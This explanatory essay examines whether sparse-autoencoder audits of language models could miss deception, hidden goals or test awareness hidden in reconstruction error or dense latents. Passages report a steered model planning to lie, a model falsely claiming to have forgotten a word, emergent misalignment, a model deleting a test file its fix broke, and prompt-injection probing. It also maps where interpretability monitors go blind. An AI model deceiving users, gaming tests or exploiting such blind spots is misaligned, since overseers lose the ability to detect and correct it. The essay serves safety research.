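# Whether safety-relevant computation could sit in the parts of a language model that sparse dictionaries leave unexplained

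## How a dictionary audit works and what it leaves unexplained

A large language model computes with long lists of numbers that people cannot easily interpret. Since about 2023, interpretability researchers, who study the insides of such models, have used sparse autoencoders to rewrite each list as a sum of a few entries from a very large dictionary. People or other language models can describe many of the entries. Safety auditors then search the described entries for signs that a model is deceiving its users, has goals its developers did not intend, or has noticed that someone is testing it.

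The rewriting is never exact. Part of each list stays outside the dictionary, and some dictionary entries are active on so much text that it is hard to say what they stand for. This leftover matters more because auditors report what they did not find as well as what they found. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, the safety report released with the model in 2025, says that a dictionary search found no features for deception or secrecy, but adds that the experiments were far from airtight. How reassuring this result is depends partly on whether a deception could sit in the leftover.

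### Activations, directions and the sparse autoencoder

A language model processes text as tokens (words or pieces of words), which pass through a stack of layers. At each layer and token position, the model computes a vector of d numbers called the activation. In small open models, d is in the low thousands. Most dictionary work studies the residual stream, the vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to.

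Two hypotheses motivate the method. Under the linear representation hypothesis, each concept corresponds to a direction in this d-dimensional space. For example, the further an activation extends along the direction for the Golden Gate Bridge, the more strongly the bridge is represented in the model's processing. Under the superposition hypothesis, models represent more concepts than they have dimensions by using directions that are almost perpendicular. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) relied on both hypotheses in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, where they applied the method to Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3 Sonnet. They described the theory as pragmatically useful but not yet well tested.

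A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that tries to recover the directions without anyone listing the concepts in advance. For an activation x it computes:

z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = Wz + b

e = x − x̂

The encoder, in the top line, turns the d numbers of x into a much longer list z, and ReLU sets every negative entry to zero. Each entry of z belongs to one latent, and z_i is that latent's activation strength on this token. The decoder then rebuilds the activation: latent i adds its own fixed direction w_i, a column of W, in proportion to z_i, and the bias b adds the same vector every time. Rearranging the last two lines gives

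x = b + z₁w₁ + z₂w₂ + … + z_m w_m + e

and e is the reconstruction error. A latent that has acquired a human-readable meaning is a dictionary feature.

Training minimises ‖e‖² plus a penalty, λ times the sum of the activation strengths (each weighted by the length of its w_i). A higher λ means fewer active latents and a larger error. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, replaced the penalty with TopK, which keeps the k largest entries of z and sets the rest to zero. A dictionary is uninformative at either extreme of k. With k close to d, reconstruction becomes trivial. With k = 1 and an infinitely wide dictionary, the SAE could reconstruct every activation perfectly by giving each one its own latent. Dictionaries used in practice have tens or hundreds of active latents per token, out of thousands or millions, and whatever would take too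 many latents to reconstruct stays in e.

Researchers usually grade a dictionary's fit by explained variance, which is 1 minus the ratio of the average ‖e‖² to the average ‖x − x̄‖², where x is the activation, x̄ is its mean, and e is the reconstruction error. The Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries explained at least 65% of the variance, which leaves up to 35% unexplained. The measure depends only on the lengths of these vectors, so a short component that determines the model's answer adds less to the score than a long one that has no effect on it.

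### The audit, step by step

A dictionary audit starts with transcripts in which the unwanted behaviour occurs or might occur, plus some ordinary transcripts for comparison. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic used invented scenarios designed to elicit misbehaviour (honeypots), along with blackmail, sabotage and financial-crime scenarios. It used random chat questions and documents from the pretraining data as controls.

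Next the auditor runs the text through the model and the SAE, averages each latent's strength over the tokens, and ranks the latents by how much their averages differ between two kinds of prompt, or between two versions of a model on the same prompts. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), OpenAI researchers compared GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning it on narrow sets of bad advice and insecure code, which had made it misbehave far outside those topics. Out of 2.1 million latents, they kept the 1,000 whose average strength had risen most.

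Then someone reads the labels. A language model typically writes each label from excerpts on which the latent fires, and sometimes also from the output tokens that the latent's direction w_i makes more likely. Anthropic labelled most latents this way and wrote labels by hand for a few of special interest.

The last step is steering, which means adding or subtracting a multiple of w_i from the activations at every token and observing how the model's behaviour changes. The OpenAI team steered with all 1,000 candidates, adjusted the strength so that no more than 10% of answers became incoherent, and ended with the ten latents that most strongly controlled the misbehaviour. Because they steered before interpreting, they didn't have to interpret all 1,000. The strongest latent fires on quotes from morally questionable characters, and they named it "toxic persona". Adding it made the original GPT-4o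 misbehave, and subtracting it made the fine-tuned models behave better. This is about as good as the method gets, and it helped that the researchers knew what behaviour they were looking for and that the behaviour had latents that tracked it.

### The Claude 3 Sonnet features

Much of the hope that an audit could find deception by reading a dictionary comes from the 2024 work on Claude 3 Sonnet. Templeton and colleagues trained three SAEs on the model's middle layer, with about 1, 4 and 34 million latents. On average, fewer than 300 latents in each SAE were active on a given token. Because nobody can read 34 million labels, they searched for relevant latents by writing prompts about a concept, noting which latents fired on all of them, and discarding any that also fired on contrasting "negative" prompts.

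The researchers found latents for treacherous turns, for biding one's time and hiding strength, for manipulation, for secrecy, and for people lying about what they have done. Under "situational awareness" they listed latents for realising that a situation is not what one thought, for covert surveillance and for hidden meanings. Some of the latents changed the model's behaviour in the expected direction. When the researchers held the secrecy latent at five times its maximum, Claude planned in its scratchpad to lie to the user. In another test they told the model to forget a word, which it cannot do, and it replied that it had. A latent for inner conflict was active just before the reply. When they raised that latent to twice its maximum, the model gave the word and wrote that it could not really forget it.

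These results are easy to over-read. The top excerpts for "biding time" are mostly lines about patience and revenge that could come from films, so the latent marks text about treachery. The excerpts don't show whether it would also fire while the model itself was biding its time. None of the situational-awareness latents concerns a model recognising that it is being tested. The researchers distinguished knowing about lies, being capable of lying and actually lying, and wrote that they had not shown any of the features to be useful for safety.

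### Where content drops out

The steps above pass over several parts of the activation, for different reasons.

A dictionary audit does not examine the error at any step. The error has no entry in z, so it cannot appear in a ranking, and it has no label to read. Steering also leaves it unchanged. Templeton and colleagues split the activation into x̂ and e, changed one latent inside x̂, and added e back unaltered before the model went on computing. This is sensible if one wants the model to keep working, but it means that an auditor can learn from a successful steering experiment only what a latent does with the error in place. The experiment does not measure what the error contributed.

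The bias b has the same value on every token, so it cannot differ between a suspect transcript and an ordinary one. If a model carried some component at constant strength everywhere, a well-fitted SAE could store it in b rather than in a feature, and no audit would examine it there. Using one SAE to compare two versions of a model partly solves this problem. Because b stays fixed, any constant shift between the versions has to appear in the latents or in the error.

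Excluding dense latents from an audit is less straightforward. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025) defines them as latents active on more than 10% of tokens and notes that they are hard to interpret from their activation patterns. The paper also explains what some of them do, so those no longer count as unexplained. Many researchers have treated dense latents as a defect. *Features that Make a Difference* (2024) describes latents that fire on many, possibly unrelated, patterns as uninformative. In *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which studies a protein model, the researchers first sampled latents from a high-frequency band, found that almost none were clearly interpretable, and moved their search to lower frequencies.

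An audit can lose a dense latent at more than one point. A filter that discards every latent that fires on the negative prompts will nearly always discard a dense one, since it fires on almost any prompt of reasonable length. A ranking by average change will keep the latent if its strength has shifted, but an auditor looking for deception may then skip it because its label seems irrelevant. Among the latents that rose most on the honeypot prompts during Claude Sonnet 4.5's later training, "Fake or suspicious content" ranked first and "Word fragments and partial tokens" ranked third. On the financial-crime prompts, "Continuous conversational and narrative text flow" ranked fifth. The word-fragment and text-flow labels are the kind such an auditor would skip, but Anthropic published them without firing frequencies, so they may or may not belong to dense latents.

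Automated audits can skip hard-to-interpret latents by design. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 56 models with planted behaviours, gives its auditing agent an SAE tool that takes the 50 strongest latents at each token. A language model then judges whether those latents share a theme, and the tool discards low-scoring positions as probable noise. A latent with no theme of its own would tend to lower its position's score, making the tool more likely to discard that position.

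Another weakness of labels is that they are often based on a latent's strongest examples. The pipeline in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) writes each explanation from the ten highest-activating sentences. This is a fair sample for a latent that fires a few dozen times in a corpus, but a latent that fires on 20% of a million tokens fires 200,000 times, and ten extreme cases may have little to do with the rest. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) reports significantly better explanation scores when the examples come from the whole range of activation strengths. Some later pipelines mix strengths, including the one in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which uses up to ten top examples and five from each quartile. Templeton and colleagues defended focusing on the top examples, arguing that the largest activations have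 the most effect on behaviour. That argument is reasonable for a sparse latent but weaker for one that contributes mostly through its middling activations.

### Four ways to miss a signal

Suppose a model is deceiving someone and the audit finds nothing. This could have at least four explanations, which people often confuse even though they require different remedies.

The signal may be in the reconstruction error e. In that case, the activations differ between honest and deceptive transcripts, but the codes z look alike. Better labels cannot help, because no latent captures the difference.

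The safety-relevant information may be in a dense latent. The SAE has then captured it, and anyone could read the latent's activation, z_i. But the latent is active in both honest and deceptive transcripts, and the information is in how strongly it fires. Auditors overlook the latent because a filter has removed it or its label is too vague.

A sparse latent may carry the signal but have the wrong label, or none. Gao and colleagues describe a latent that fires at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", but an explanation that it fires on every "stop" still scored well. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, took latents that fire more on reasoning than on other text and inserted a few of the tokens associated with them into passages with no reasoning. Between 45% and 90% of these latents fired on the altered passages,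 so an auditor who trusted the label "reasoning" would have mistaken the presence of certain words for reasoning. The example texts for Claude 3 Sonnet came from public web collections with no assistant conversations, so in an audit of chat behaviour, a latent's label could be based on text quite unlike the text under audit.

Finally, the dictionary may never have learned the feature because it was too rare. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, but Templeton and colleagues found latents for only about 60% of them in their largest dictionary. Their rule of thumb was that a dictionary needs on the order of a billion working latents to include one for a concept that appears once in a billion tokens. A safety-relevant example appears in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic published in April 2026. During training, the model had deleted a test file that its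 own fix had broken. A tool that turns activations into short plain-language descriptions produced descriptions of a hypothetical grader on roughly 10% of the tokens, although the model wrote nothing about grading. The SAE showed a latent for self-aware rule-breaking but none for awareness of a grader. Anthropic suspected that the dictionary might be too small, which is plausible, but a mislabelled latent or a signal in the reconstruction error would have produced the same result.

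The rest of this discussion concerns only the unexplained residue, which consists of the error e and the dense latents nobody has accounted for. The boundary between this residue and rare features is blurred. When a concept has no latent of its own, other latents may express it in combination (a latent for large non-capital cities and one for New York State together pick out New York City), and whatever they cannot express ends up in e. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) therefore treats absent features as one component of the error. A larger dictionary trained on more of the right text should eventually pick up a rare feature, but a harder possibility is that some content stays in the error, or in an unreadable dense latent, however large the dictionary grows.

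### What a find in the residue would look like

Three kinds of computation count as safety-relevant here. The first is deception, in which the model represents that what it is about to say is false or misleading and says it anyway. The second is pursuit of a goal that shapes the model's choices across many tasks and that its developers did not intend. The third is situational awareness, which is the model's information about its own circumstances. The form that matters most for audits is evaluation awareness, the recognition that someone is testing it. In each case, an audit should look for a state that the model acts on. A representation of the topic is not enough, since any model trained on novels has a representation of treachery.

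To show that such a state sits in the error, a researcher could train one probe (a simple, usually linear classifier) on e to tell deceptive from honest transcripts, and another on z. If the probe on e succeeds on new transcripts where the probe on z fails, the dictionary has lost information about the deception. Success on e alone would prove very little, because e is computed from x, so anything readable from e is in principle readable from x too. For a dense latent, the corresponding test is whether its strength tracks the deception when the labelled sparse latents do not.

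A probe can find information that the model doesn't use. To find out whether the model uses it, the researcher has to remove the error, or just the direction the probe found, and check that this changes the deceptive behaviour and that a random change of the same size does not. Researchers often skip this step. In the Mythos Preview case, Anthropic did not test whether the model's unspoken awareness of a grader affected its behaviour.

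## Theoretical reasons a sparse dictionary could miss a goal or a deception

An SAE is trained to keep reconstruction error small while using few active latents. This objective contains no information about goals, deception or tests. A variable (any quantity the model represents, such as whether someone is testing it) gets its own latent only if that improves the objective. We can therefore predict from the objective which variables a dictionary would tend to leave out.

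### What an always-on variable costs

In a TopK dictionary whose latents have nearly perpendicular directions of length 1, a latent with strength z removes about z² of squared error from a token. A variable that is always on needs one of the k places on every token, so it gets a latent only if that latent removes more error than the weakest one it would displace. A variable that comes up once in ten thousand tokens would displace another latent only that often.

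This competition doesn't affect a variable that never changes, because the bias b can represent it. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) note in *Sparse but Wrong* that the usual design also subtracts b before encoding, which centres the data on its mean, so the latents only have to represent deviations from that mean.

A little algebra covers the cases in between. Suppose a yes/no variable moves the activation by a distance g along one direction, and its value is "yes" on a fraction p of tokens. Without a latent for it, the best b sits at the average, and the variable leaves a mean squared error of p(1 − p)g². A latent that fires on the "yes" tokens removes all of this and uses p places per token on average. The error removed per place is

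p(1 − p)g² / p = (1 − p)g²

which is close to g² for a rare variable and falls to zero as p approaches 1.

A dictionary can avoid this by letting the bias hold the "yes" state while a latent marks the "no" state, which uses 1 − p places and removes pg² per place. A goal active on 95% of tokens could then appear as a latent that fires on the other 5%, labelled with whatever those tokens have in common. The amount removed per place is lowest, at g²/2, for a variable that is on half the time. So for a yes/no variable, density alone reduces the amount removed per place by at most a factor of two. The gap g matters much more, because it is squared and can differ between variables by orders of magnitude.

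Being common can also help a variable get a dictionary entry, because the number of entries is limited and an entry for a common variable reduces the error on more tokens. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested four kinds of SAE on artificial activations built from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, with similar strengths and very different frequencies. All four explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the true directions, and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. The recovered directions were almost entirely the most frequent ones, so frequency by itself seems to favour a variable. However, even the most common direction was active in only about 6% of samples, which is below the usual threshold for a dense latent, and none was especially faint, so the experiment did not directly test dense or faint variables.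 Even so, I think it supports the same conclusion as the algebra, that a strong standing variable probably gets a latent, which will be dense, and a faint one probably stays in the error.

Some learned behaviour does come close to a constant. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) examines models fine-tuned with LoRA, which trains a small add-on matrix and leaves the original weights alone. It compares the vectors that the add-on contributed on a training example and on an unrelated passage about the battle of Trafalgar. Nearly all 40 lay along a single line. An SAE trained on such a model would put the average of these vectors into its constant term b, and only changes in their length or sign would reach the latents or the error.

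A variable can also be constant in the SAE's training text and then change during an audit. For example, web pages rarely contain signs that a model is being tested. If a variable that tracks testing stays at "no" throughout that text, the bias b absorbs the "no" state and no latent forms for the variable. When it switches to "yes", the change goes into the error e or slightly alters the activations of latents for other things.

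### Absorption and mixing

A dictionary can also give a variable a latent that misrepresents it. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) describes how this happens when one feature implies another, as the word "short" implies "starts with S". Let f₁ be the direction for the general feature and f₂ the direction for the specific one, both of length 1 and perpendicular. When both features are present, a faithful dictionary activates two latents at strength 1 and incurs a sparsity penalty of 2λ. Suppose instead that the general feature is absorbed into the specific one, so that the second latent has the direction f₁ + f₂, whose length is √2, and the first is inactive on these tokens. The reconstruction is still exact, but the penalty falls to about 1.41λ. Under TopK, absorption frees one of the k places for another latent.

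The researchers first showed this with four artificial features and four latents. The SAE recovered all four features when they occurred independently, but showed absorption when one feature could occur only alongside another. They then found a latent in a public dictionary for Google's Gemma 2 2B that seemed to mark words starting with S but did not fire on "short". A latent for the word "short" fired instead, and removing the "starts with S" component from that latent eliminated its effect on the model's spelling answer. Absorption occurred in every SAE they tested and was more common in wider and sparser dictionaries, so using a larger dictionary does not solve the problem.

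The same could happen to a feature for "this is a test". A dictionary might have a general latent for tests that doesn't activate on invented blackmail scenarios, because a latent for blackmail scenarios already includes the general test direction. A goal that is active on most tokens is an extreme case, since nearly every other feature occurs alongside it, and its direction could end up spread over thousands of latents with unrelated labels. But in both examples the signal is still in x̂, so absorption can make an audit fail even if none of the signal is in the unexplained residue.

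Choosing too few active latents causes a related distortion. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built a toy model with five features, two of them active on average, and made one feature tend to occur with the other four. An SAE with an average of 2 active latents recovered all five features. When the average was 1.8, the latents for the other four features each picked up part of the first feature, even though training started from the correct solution. When they made the correlation negative, those latents picked up a negative part of it instead.

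When too few latents can be active, mixing features can give a lower error than a correct dictionary, which must leave some features out. Suppose only one latent can be active, and two features of strength 1 occur together on 40% of tokens, while the first occurs alone on another 40%. A correct dictionary loses one feature whenever both occur, for an average squared error of 0.4. Turning the first latent halfway towards the second feature reconstructs the pair exactly. The reconstruction is worse when the first feature occurs alone, but the average error falls to 0.2. In a larger toy model with 50 features, about 11 of them active at a time, an SAE limited to 5 active latents had an error of 2.73, against 4.88 for the correct dictionary under the same limit. The mixing was worst for the most frequent features.

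Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that a dictionary should use around 200 active features per token for the two small language models they tested, and report that public dictionaries often use fewer than 100. Each variable that a model represents on every token adds one to the number needed, so the shortage would be worse in a model with many such variables.

*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) derives the best possible SAE for an idealised arrangement of features and shows that this SAE represents a feature too weakly, or loses it altogether, when the feature shares dimensions with many others.

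These arguments mostly concern the dictionary that minimises the training loss, and real training may not find it. Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, trained 200 SAEs on artificial data in which some features implied others. None recovered the full dictionary, and none merged features as the theory predicts. The SAEs reconstructed the data nearly perfectly, but their learned directions were typically far from the true ones, and about ten times too many latents were active. These results make the theory less useful for predicting how a given dictionary will fail, but they give little reason to trust the dictionaries.

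### Why explained variance says little about importance

Suppose the activations have a total variance of 1 and the dictionary explains 90% of it. If the remaining 0.10 is spread evenly over 1,000 directions, each has a variance of 0.0001 and a standard deviation of 0.01. A yes/no signal along one of these directions, with two equally common states 0.06 apart, would add 0.03² = 0.0009 of variance, which is under 0.1% of the total. Yet the two states would be six standard deviations of the noise apart. If that noise is normally distributed, a threshold halfway between the states would misclassify only about one token in 740.

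Training puts little pressure on the dictionary to include this signal. If the dictionary uses 100 active latents per token to explain 0.90 of the variance, each reduces the unexplained share by 0.009 on average. By the earlier formula, a latent for the signal would reduce it by 0.06²/2 = 0.0018 per place, a fifth as much. A later layer could still use the signal by applying a large weight to that direction.

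The example assumes that the noise is even and that something causes the model to represent an important variable faintly. Experiments on small networks support the more general point that a feature's share of the variance can differ from its importance. *Representation biases* (2025) describes a network trained to report two properties of its input, one easy to compute and one hard. Both mattered equally to the task, but the easy property accounted for much more of the variance, and most units responded to it. The network's overall representations closely resembled those of a network trained only on the easy property. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) attributes such differences partly to which feature a network learns first and partly to the larger number of ways to represent a complex feature.

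Deception might be a hard property in this sense because it depends on what is true, what the listener believes and what the model is about to say. Nobody has shown that large language models represent deception faintly for this reason.

### Standing and momentary variables

A decision to lie in the next sentence is active for only a few tokens, which suits a sparse dictionary. The main danger is that such decisions were too rare in the SAE's training text for it to learn them. A persistent goal, or the belief that a conversation is a test, could stay active for thousands of tokens. Variables like these are the safety-relevant ones most likely to be dense, and therefore a poor fit for a sparse dictionary.

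Standard SAEs handle each token separately. *Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager and colleagues, 2025) shows that this amounts to assuming that latents are independent from one token to the next and that each token needs about the same number of them. Language models violate both assumptions. In the two models studied, the preceding 500 tokens accounted for up to 80% of an activation's variance, and activations took more dimensions to describe as the text went on. The paper also proves that if an SAE has too few active latents for the number of dimensions in which activations vary, neighbouring activations will sometimes switch on different latents. A smoothly changing state could then look like a series of unrelated, brief ones.

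The reconstruction error contains some information about earlier context. Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, found that after a latent fires, later activations stay aligned with its direction for some time. They removed part of the error on new text by using latent strengths from earlier tokens to correct the reconstruction of later ones. The improvement disappeared when they took the earlier strengths from unrelated documents. The experiment does not show that any of this information concerns goals or tests.

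The same researchers built an SAE whose latents carry part of their strength forward from token to token. They tested it on prompt injection, in which someone hides malicious instructions in text that an AI agent reads. A probe trained on standard SAE latents at the end of the hidden instructions fell towards chance when applied up to 350 tokens later. A probe on the slowest 1% of the new latents kept more of the signal. Part of this advantage comes from the SAE's design, since these latents would carry the signal forward even if the language model's own activations did not. The slow latents were also harder to explain from examples than the fast ones.

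Averaging over tokens is another way to recover a signal that persists across them. In *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026) trained an SAE on the average activation over a whole turn of conversation. In one example, an assistant wrongly wrote that the highest number below 100 without the digit 9 is 95. The turn-averaged SAE had active latents for incorrect answers to such puzzles, while an ordinary SAE had latents for digits and numerical reasoning but none for the error. The researchers chose this example for its contrast. In a broader comparison, a language model judged that the turn-averaged latents described the turn more completely in 88% of pairings with other methods.

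A standing signal can also be much fainter than the one in the variance example, because attention layers can average over earlier tokens. If the gap were 0.006 instead of 0.06, the two states would be only 0.6 standard deviations apart on any one token, and the signal would account for less than 0.001% of the variance. If the noise were independent between tokens, averaging over 100 of them would reduce it tenfold and restore the separation to six standard deviations. Real noise is correlated between tokens, so the layers would need to average over more than 100.

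But a belief can last without being active on every token. A language model can store a conclusion at one position and use attention to look it up later. Der and colleagues cite earlier findings that the full stop after a sentence holds a summary of it, and that the last token of a name holds much of the model's information about the person or thing named. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) found in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* that Claude Sonnet 4.5's representations of emotions track whichever emotion is relevant at a given token, rather than a lasting mood. If a belief about being tested works similarly, it could be quite sparse. A goal might not appear in the activations as a separate variable if the weights simply favour the actions that serve it.

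A dictionary can be trained to find persistent variables without anyone specifying in advance which variables persist. *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes an SAE whose training encourages one group of latents to stay similar between neighbouring tokens. These latents capture meaning and context, while the rest capture grammar and other local detail. This training could help a dictionary capture some persistent variables it would otherwise leave unexplained, but a steady latent is still likely to be dense.

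### The argument for a shared, readable direction

Some interpretability researchers expect important variables to be easy to read because many circuits share them. When a model reads "Michael Jordan", it retrieves facts such as "basketball" before it is clear which ones it will need. Many circuits can produce the concept of basketball, and many others can use it. They all communicate through the residual stream, so it is efficient for the model to represent the concept with one consistent direction. In Anthropic's 2026 "global workspace" experiments, swapping one intermediate concept for another changed the model's final answer, which supports this view.

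The argument applies well to a general goal or a belief about being tested, since either would have to influence many kinds of decision. It applies less well to a narrow mechanism, such as a hidden trigger that one circuit writes and only one other reads, because those two circuits could use any direction.

But a direction can be consistent and linearly readable without being sparse. The signal in the variance example has a fixed direction, and a probe trained on labelled examples could read it almost perfectly, yet the dictionary would still leave it in the error. A variable that many circuits use on every token is also likely to be dense. The argument is therefore a reason to doubt that a model's important variables are unreadable, and a reason to search for them with probes, but it does not show that a sparse dictionary will contain them.

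Theory shows that a sparse dictionary could score well and still leave a goal or a deception unexplained, even if the model represents it simply and linearly. Finding out how likely this is requires measurement, because it depends on how strongly trained models represent such variables and on how many tokens.

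## Measurements of the reconstruction error

Larger dictionaries leave less reconstruction error, but apparently no dictionary would remove all of it. When Gao and colleagues plotted the error against the number of latents, the best-fitting curve levelled off above zero. They speculated that activations contain something denser than sparse features, perhaps similar to random noise. Engels and colleagues investigated the remaining error in a 2024 preprint, which was published in a journal in 2025.

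They used 329 public SAEs for three open models: Google's Gemma 2 2B and 9B, and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. They tested the SAEs on 300 passages of 1,024 tokens from the Pile, a large collection of public text. SAEs reconstruct the start of a passage more easily, so the researchers dropped the first 200 tokens of each, which left about 247,000 activations.

### The part that a linear map predicts

For each SAE, the researchers fitted a matrix B that predicts the error e from the activation x as well as any linear map can, and then tested it on activations it had not seen. Leaving out a constant, this splits the error into two parts:

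e = Bx + n

They call Bx the linear error and n the nonlinear error. Their main result is that Bx accounts for about half of the error, although its share ranged from 15% to 72% across SAEs. The share was lower for SAEs with more latents or more active latents.

The SAE computes e from x, so some predictability is expected, but the amount is informative. If the dictionary has no latent for some direction u, the component of x along u goes entirely into the error, and B can reproduce it exactly. The error is harder to predict if the dictionary has a latent for u that switches on only above a threshold, as in one of the SAE designs tested. For example, if the feature's strength is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the threshold is 0.5, the error grows with the strength up to 0.5 and then drops to zero, so a straight line explains only 20% of its variance.

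If a belief about being tested had its own direction and the dictionary ignored it, the belief would therefore end up in the linear part of the error. Engels and colleagues interpret the result similarly, as a sign that SAEs mostly fail to learn some large groups of directions. They also ruled out the possibility that the linear part reflects only shrinkage. The Gemma reconstructions are about 10% shorter than the original activations, so some of the error e points along the activation x. If B captured only this shrinkage, the cosine between Bx and x would be close to 1, but it was about 0.5.

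The length of the error is easier to predict than its direction. A linear probe on x explains over 90% of the variance in the error's squared length according to the paper's abstract, and between 70% and 95% according to the detailed results. Simpler predictors, such as the token's identity or the number of active latents, did much worse except in the first few layers.

### What larger dictionaries leave behind

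The researchers then compared dictionaries of different widths with about the same number of active latents. In the middle layers they studied most closely (layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B), the total error fell as the dictionary grew, but the nonlinear error stayed roughly constant. Because larger dictionaries learn additional features, the researchers concluded that the features a small dictionary misses are in its linear error. When they extrapolated the trend, some linear error also remained at very large widths. In other layers the nonlinear error fell somewhat with width, although there were fewer dictionaries to compare. The evidence that nonlinear error would persist at any width comes mainly from the two middle layers.

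Larger dictionaries also have high error on the same tokens as smaller ones. Multiplying a small SAE's squared error on each token by a single constant predicted a larger SAE's error on that token well. The prediction was less accurate when the two SAEs differed more in size, but it was still good. On a sample of 100 tokens, the linear error shrank as the dictionary grew, while the nonlinear error mostly did not. An auditor who finds that a dictionary reconstructs some kind of transcript badly should therefore not expect a larger dictionary of the same type to fix the problem, even if its average score is better.

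It is less clear whether the nonlinear error contains features that a dictionary could learn. Engels and colleagues tested this partly by trying to predict the error's squared length. If a vector is a sum of nearly perpendicular features with strengths a_i, its squared length is about the sum of the a_i². A feature that is either off or close to some typical strength s has a_i² ≈ s·a_i, so the squared length should be close to a linear function of x. Whole activations pass this test almost perfectly. The nonlinear error does notably worse than the linear error, which suggests that it is not simply a sum of ordinary features.

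In another test, the researchers trained new SAEs separately on the linear and nonlinear parts of the error. They used a dictionary for which the two parts were about equal in size. The SAE for the nonlinear part left 59% of the variance unexplained, against 54% for the linear part, and its latents scored about 5 percentage points lower for interpretability. These differences were in the direction the researchers expected, but they were small. Since the SAE explained 41% of the nonlinear error, that error has some structure, but the test does not show whether the structure comes from the model or from regularities in the first SAE's mistakes.

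The researchers also tried to shrink the nonlinear error. For each activation, they replaced the SAE's encoder with a search for a better combination of the existing latents. This reduced the total unexplained variance by 3–5% but left the nonlinear error almost unchanged, so poor encoding seems to explain little of that error. However, the search kept the same number of active latents, so it could not recover weak features that this limit had excluded.

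### What the error does to the model's predictions

For an audit, the size of the error matters less than whether the model uses the information in it. One way to test this is to replace x with the reconstruction x̂ and measure how much worse the model predicts the next token. Researchers often report the result as the share of the loss recovered, where the loss measures how badly the model predicts the text. This share can be high even when the reconstruction does serious damage. If the normal loss is 2, wiping out the activation raises it to 13, and inserting x̂ raises it to 3, the dictionary recovers 91% of the loss, although a rise from 2 to 3 would be a large one for a language model.

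Engels and colleagues replaced activations at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B with the reconstruction x̂ plus either the linear or the nonlinear part of the error e. Each part reduced the damage to the model's predictions by about as much as its size predicted, with perhaps slightly more from the linear part. So the predictions depend on the nonlinear error too, even if it contains few learnable features. This doesn't prove that the nonlinear error carries information of its own, because adding back any part of e also moves the activation closer to its normal value.

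In an earlier experiment, from 2024, Wes Gurnee tested whether losing e does more harm than a random change of the same size. He used SAEs for GPT-2 small, an older and much smaller model, and replaced each activation with either its reconstruction or a random point at the same distance from the original. He measured the effect by KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of next-token probabilities are identical and grows as they move apart. In the residual stream, the reconstruction changed the predictions 2.2 to 4.5 times as much as the random point did. For SAEs trained on the outputs of attention layers, the ratio was only 0.9 to 1.7. Shrinkage did not explain the gap in the residual stream, and the reconstruction still had more than twice the effect of the random point when he replaced the activation at a single token.

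Many reconstructions did no more damage than a typical random point, but others did far more. The worst-affected tokens looked somewhat unusual, but Gurnee found no correlation between the damage and how rare a token was, and the damage to the same token could vary greatly between passages. Tokens with a large gap at one layer tended to have one at other layers too. He concluded that the failures probably depend on context.

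Gurnee called the errors pathological, but later work weakened that description. Engels and colleagues report that Heimersheim and Mendel, and then Lee and Heimersheim, replaced the random direction in Gurnee's baseline with the difference between two real activations. They found that the SAE error does about as much harm as a change of the same size towards another real activation. The original baseline was too mild because a direction drawn at random from hundreds of dimensions is likely to be one that the model hardly responds to. The newer result makes the error look less strange but gives no reason to ignore it, because the model clearly responds to the directions the error lies in.

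We can't tell from any of these experiments whether the error contains deception or a hidden goal, because they measured the average loss on ordinary text. If removing the error prevented a lie, and this raised the loss by 3 on one token in 10,000, the average loss would rise by 0.0003, which nobody would notice next to a normal loss of about 2. A large rise in the average loss could also come entirely from worse predictions of grammar and spelling.

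### Error nodes in attribution graphs

Anthropic's attribution graphs measure the error's influence differently, by tracing a single prediction back through the model. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku and a small 18-layer model. It used transcoders, relatives of SAEs that approximate what a layer's MLP block computes. The MLP block processes each token position separately, while attention moves information between positions.

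If sparse features replace every MLP block, errors build up from layer to layer. The best such replacement for the 18-layer model chose the same next token as the original on only half of the test prompts, a set that excluded the easiest predictions. When the researchers study a particular prompt, they therefore add back the part of each layer's MLP output that the features miss. This part appears in the graph as an error node, which influences later nodes but has no inputs, so nobody can trace where its content came from.

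A graph's completeness score measures how much of the input to its important nodes comes from known sources. Its replacement score measures how much of the influence on the output can be traced all the way back to the words of the prompt. In one example from the 18-layer model, completeness was 0.80 and the replacement score was 0.61, so up to 39% of the influence on the output began in error nodes. With a separate transcoder for each layer, completeness was nearly the same, at 0.78, but the replacement score fell to 0.37.

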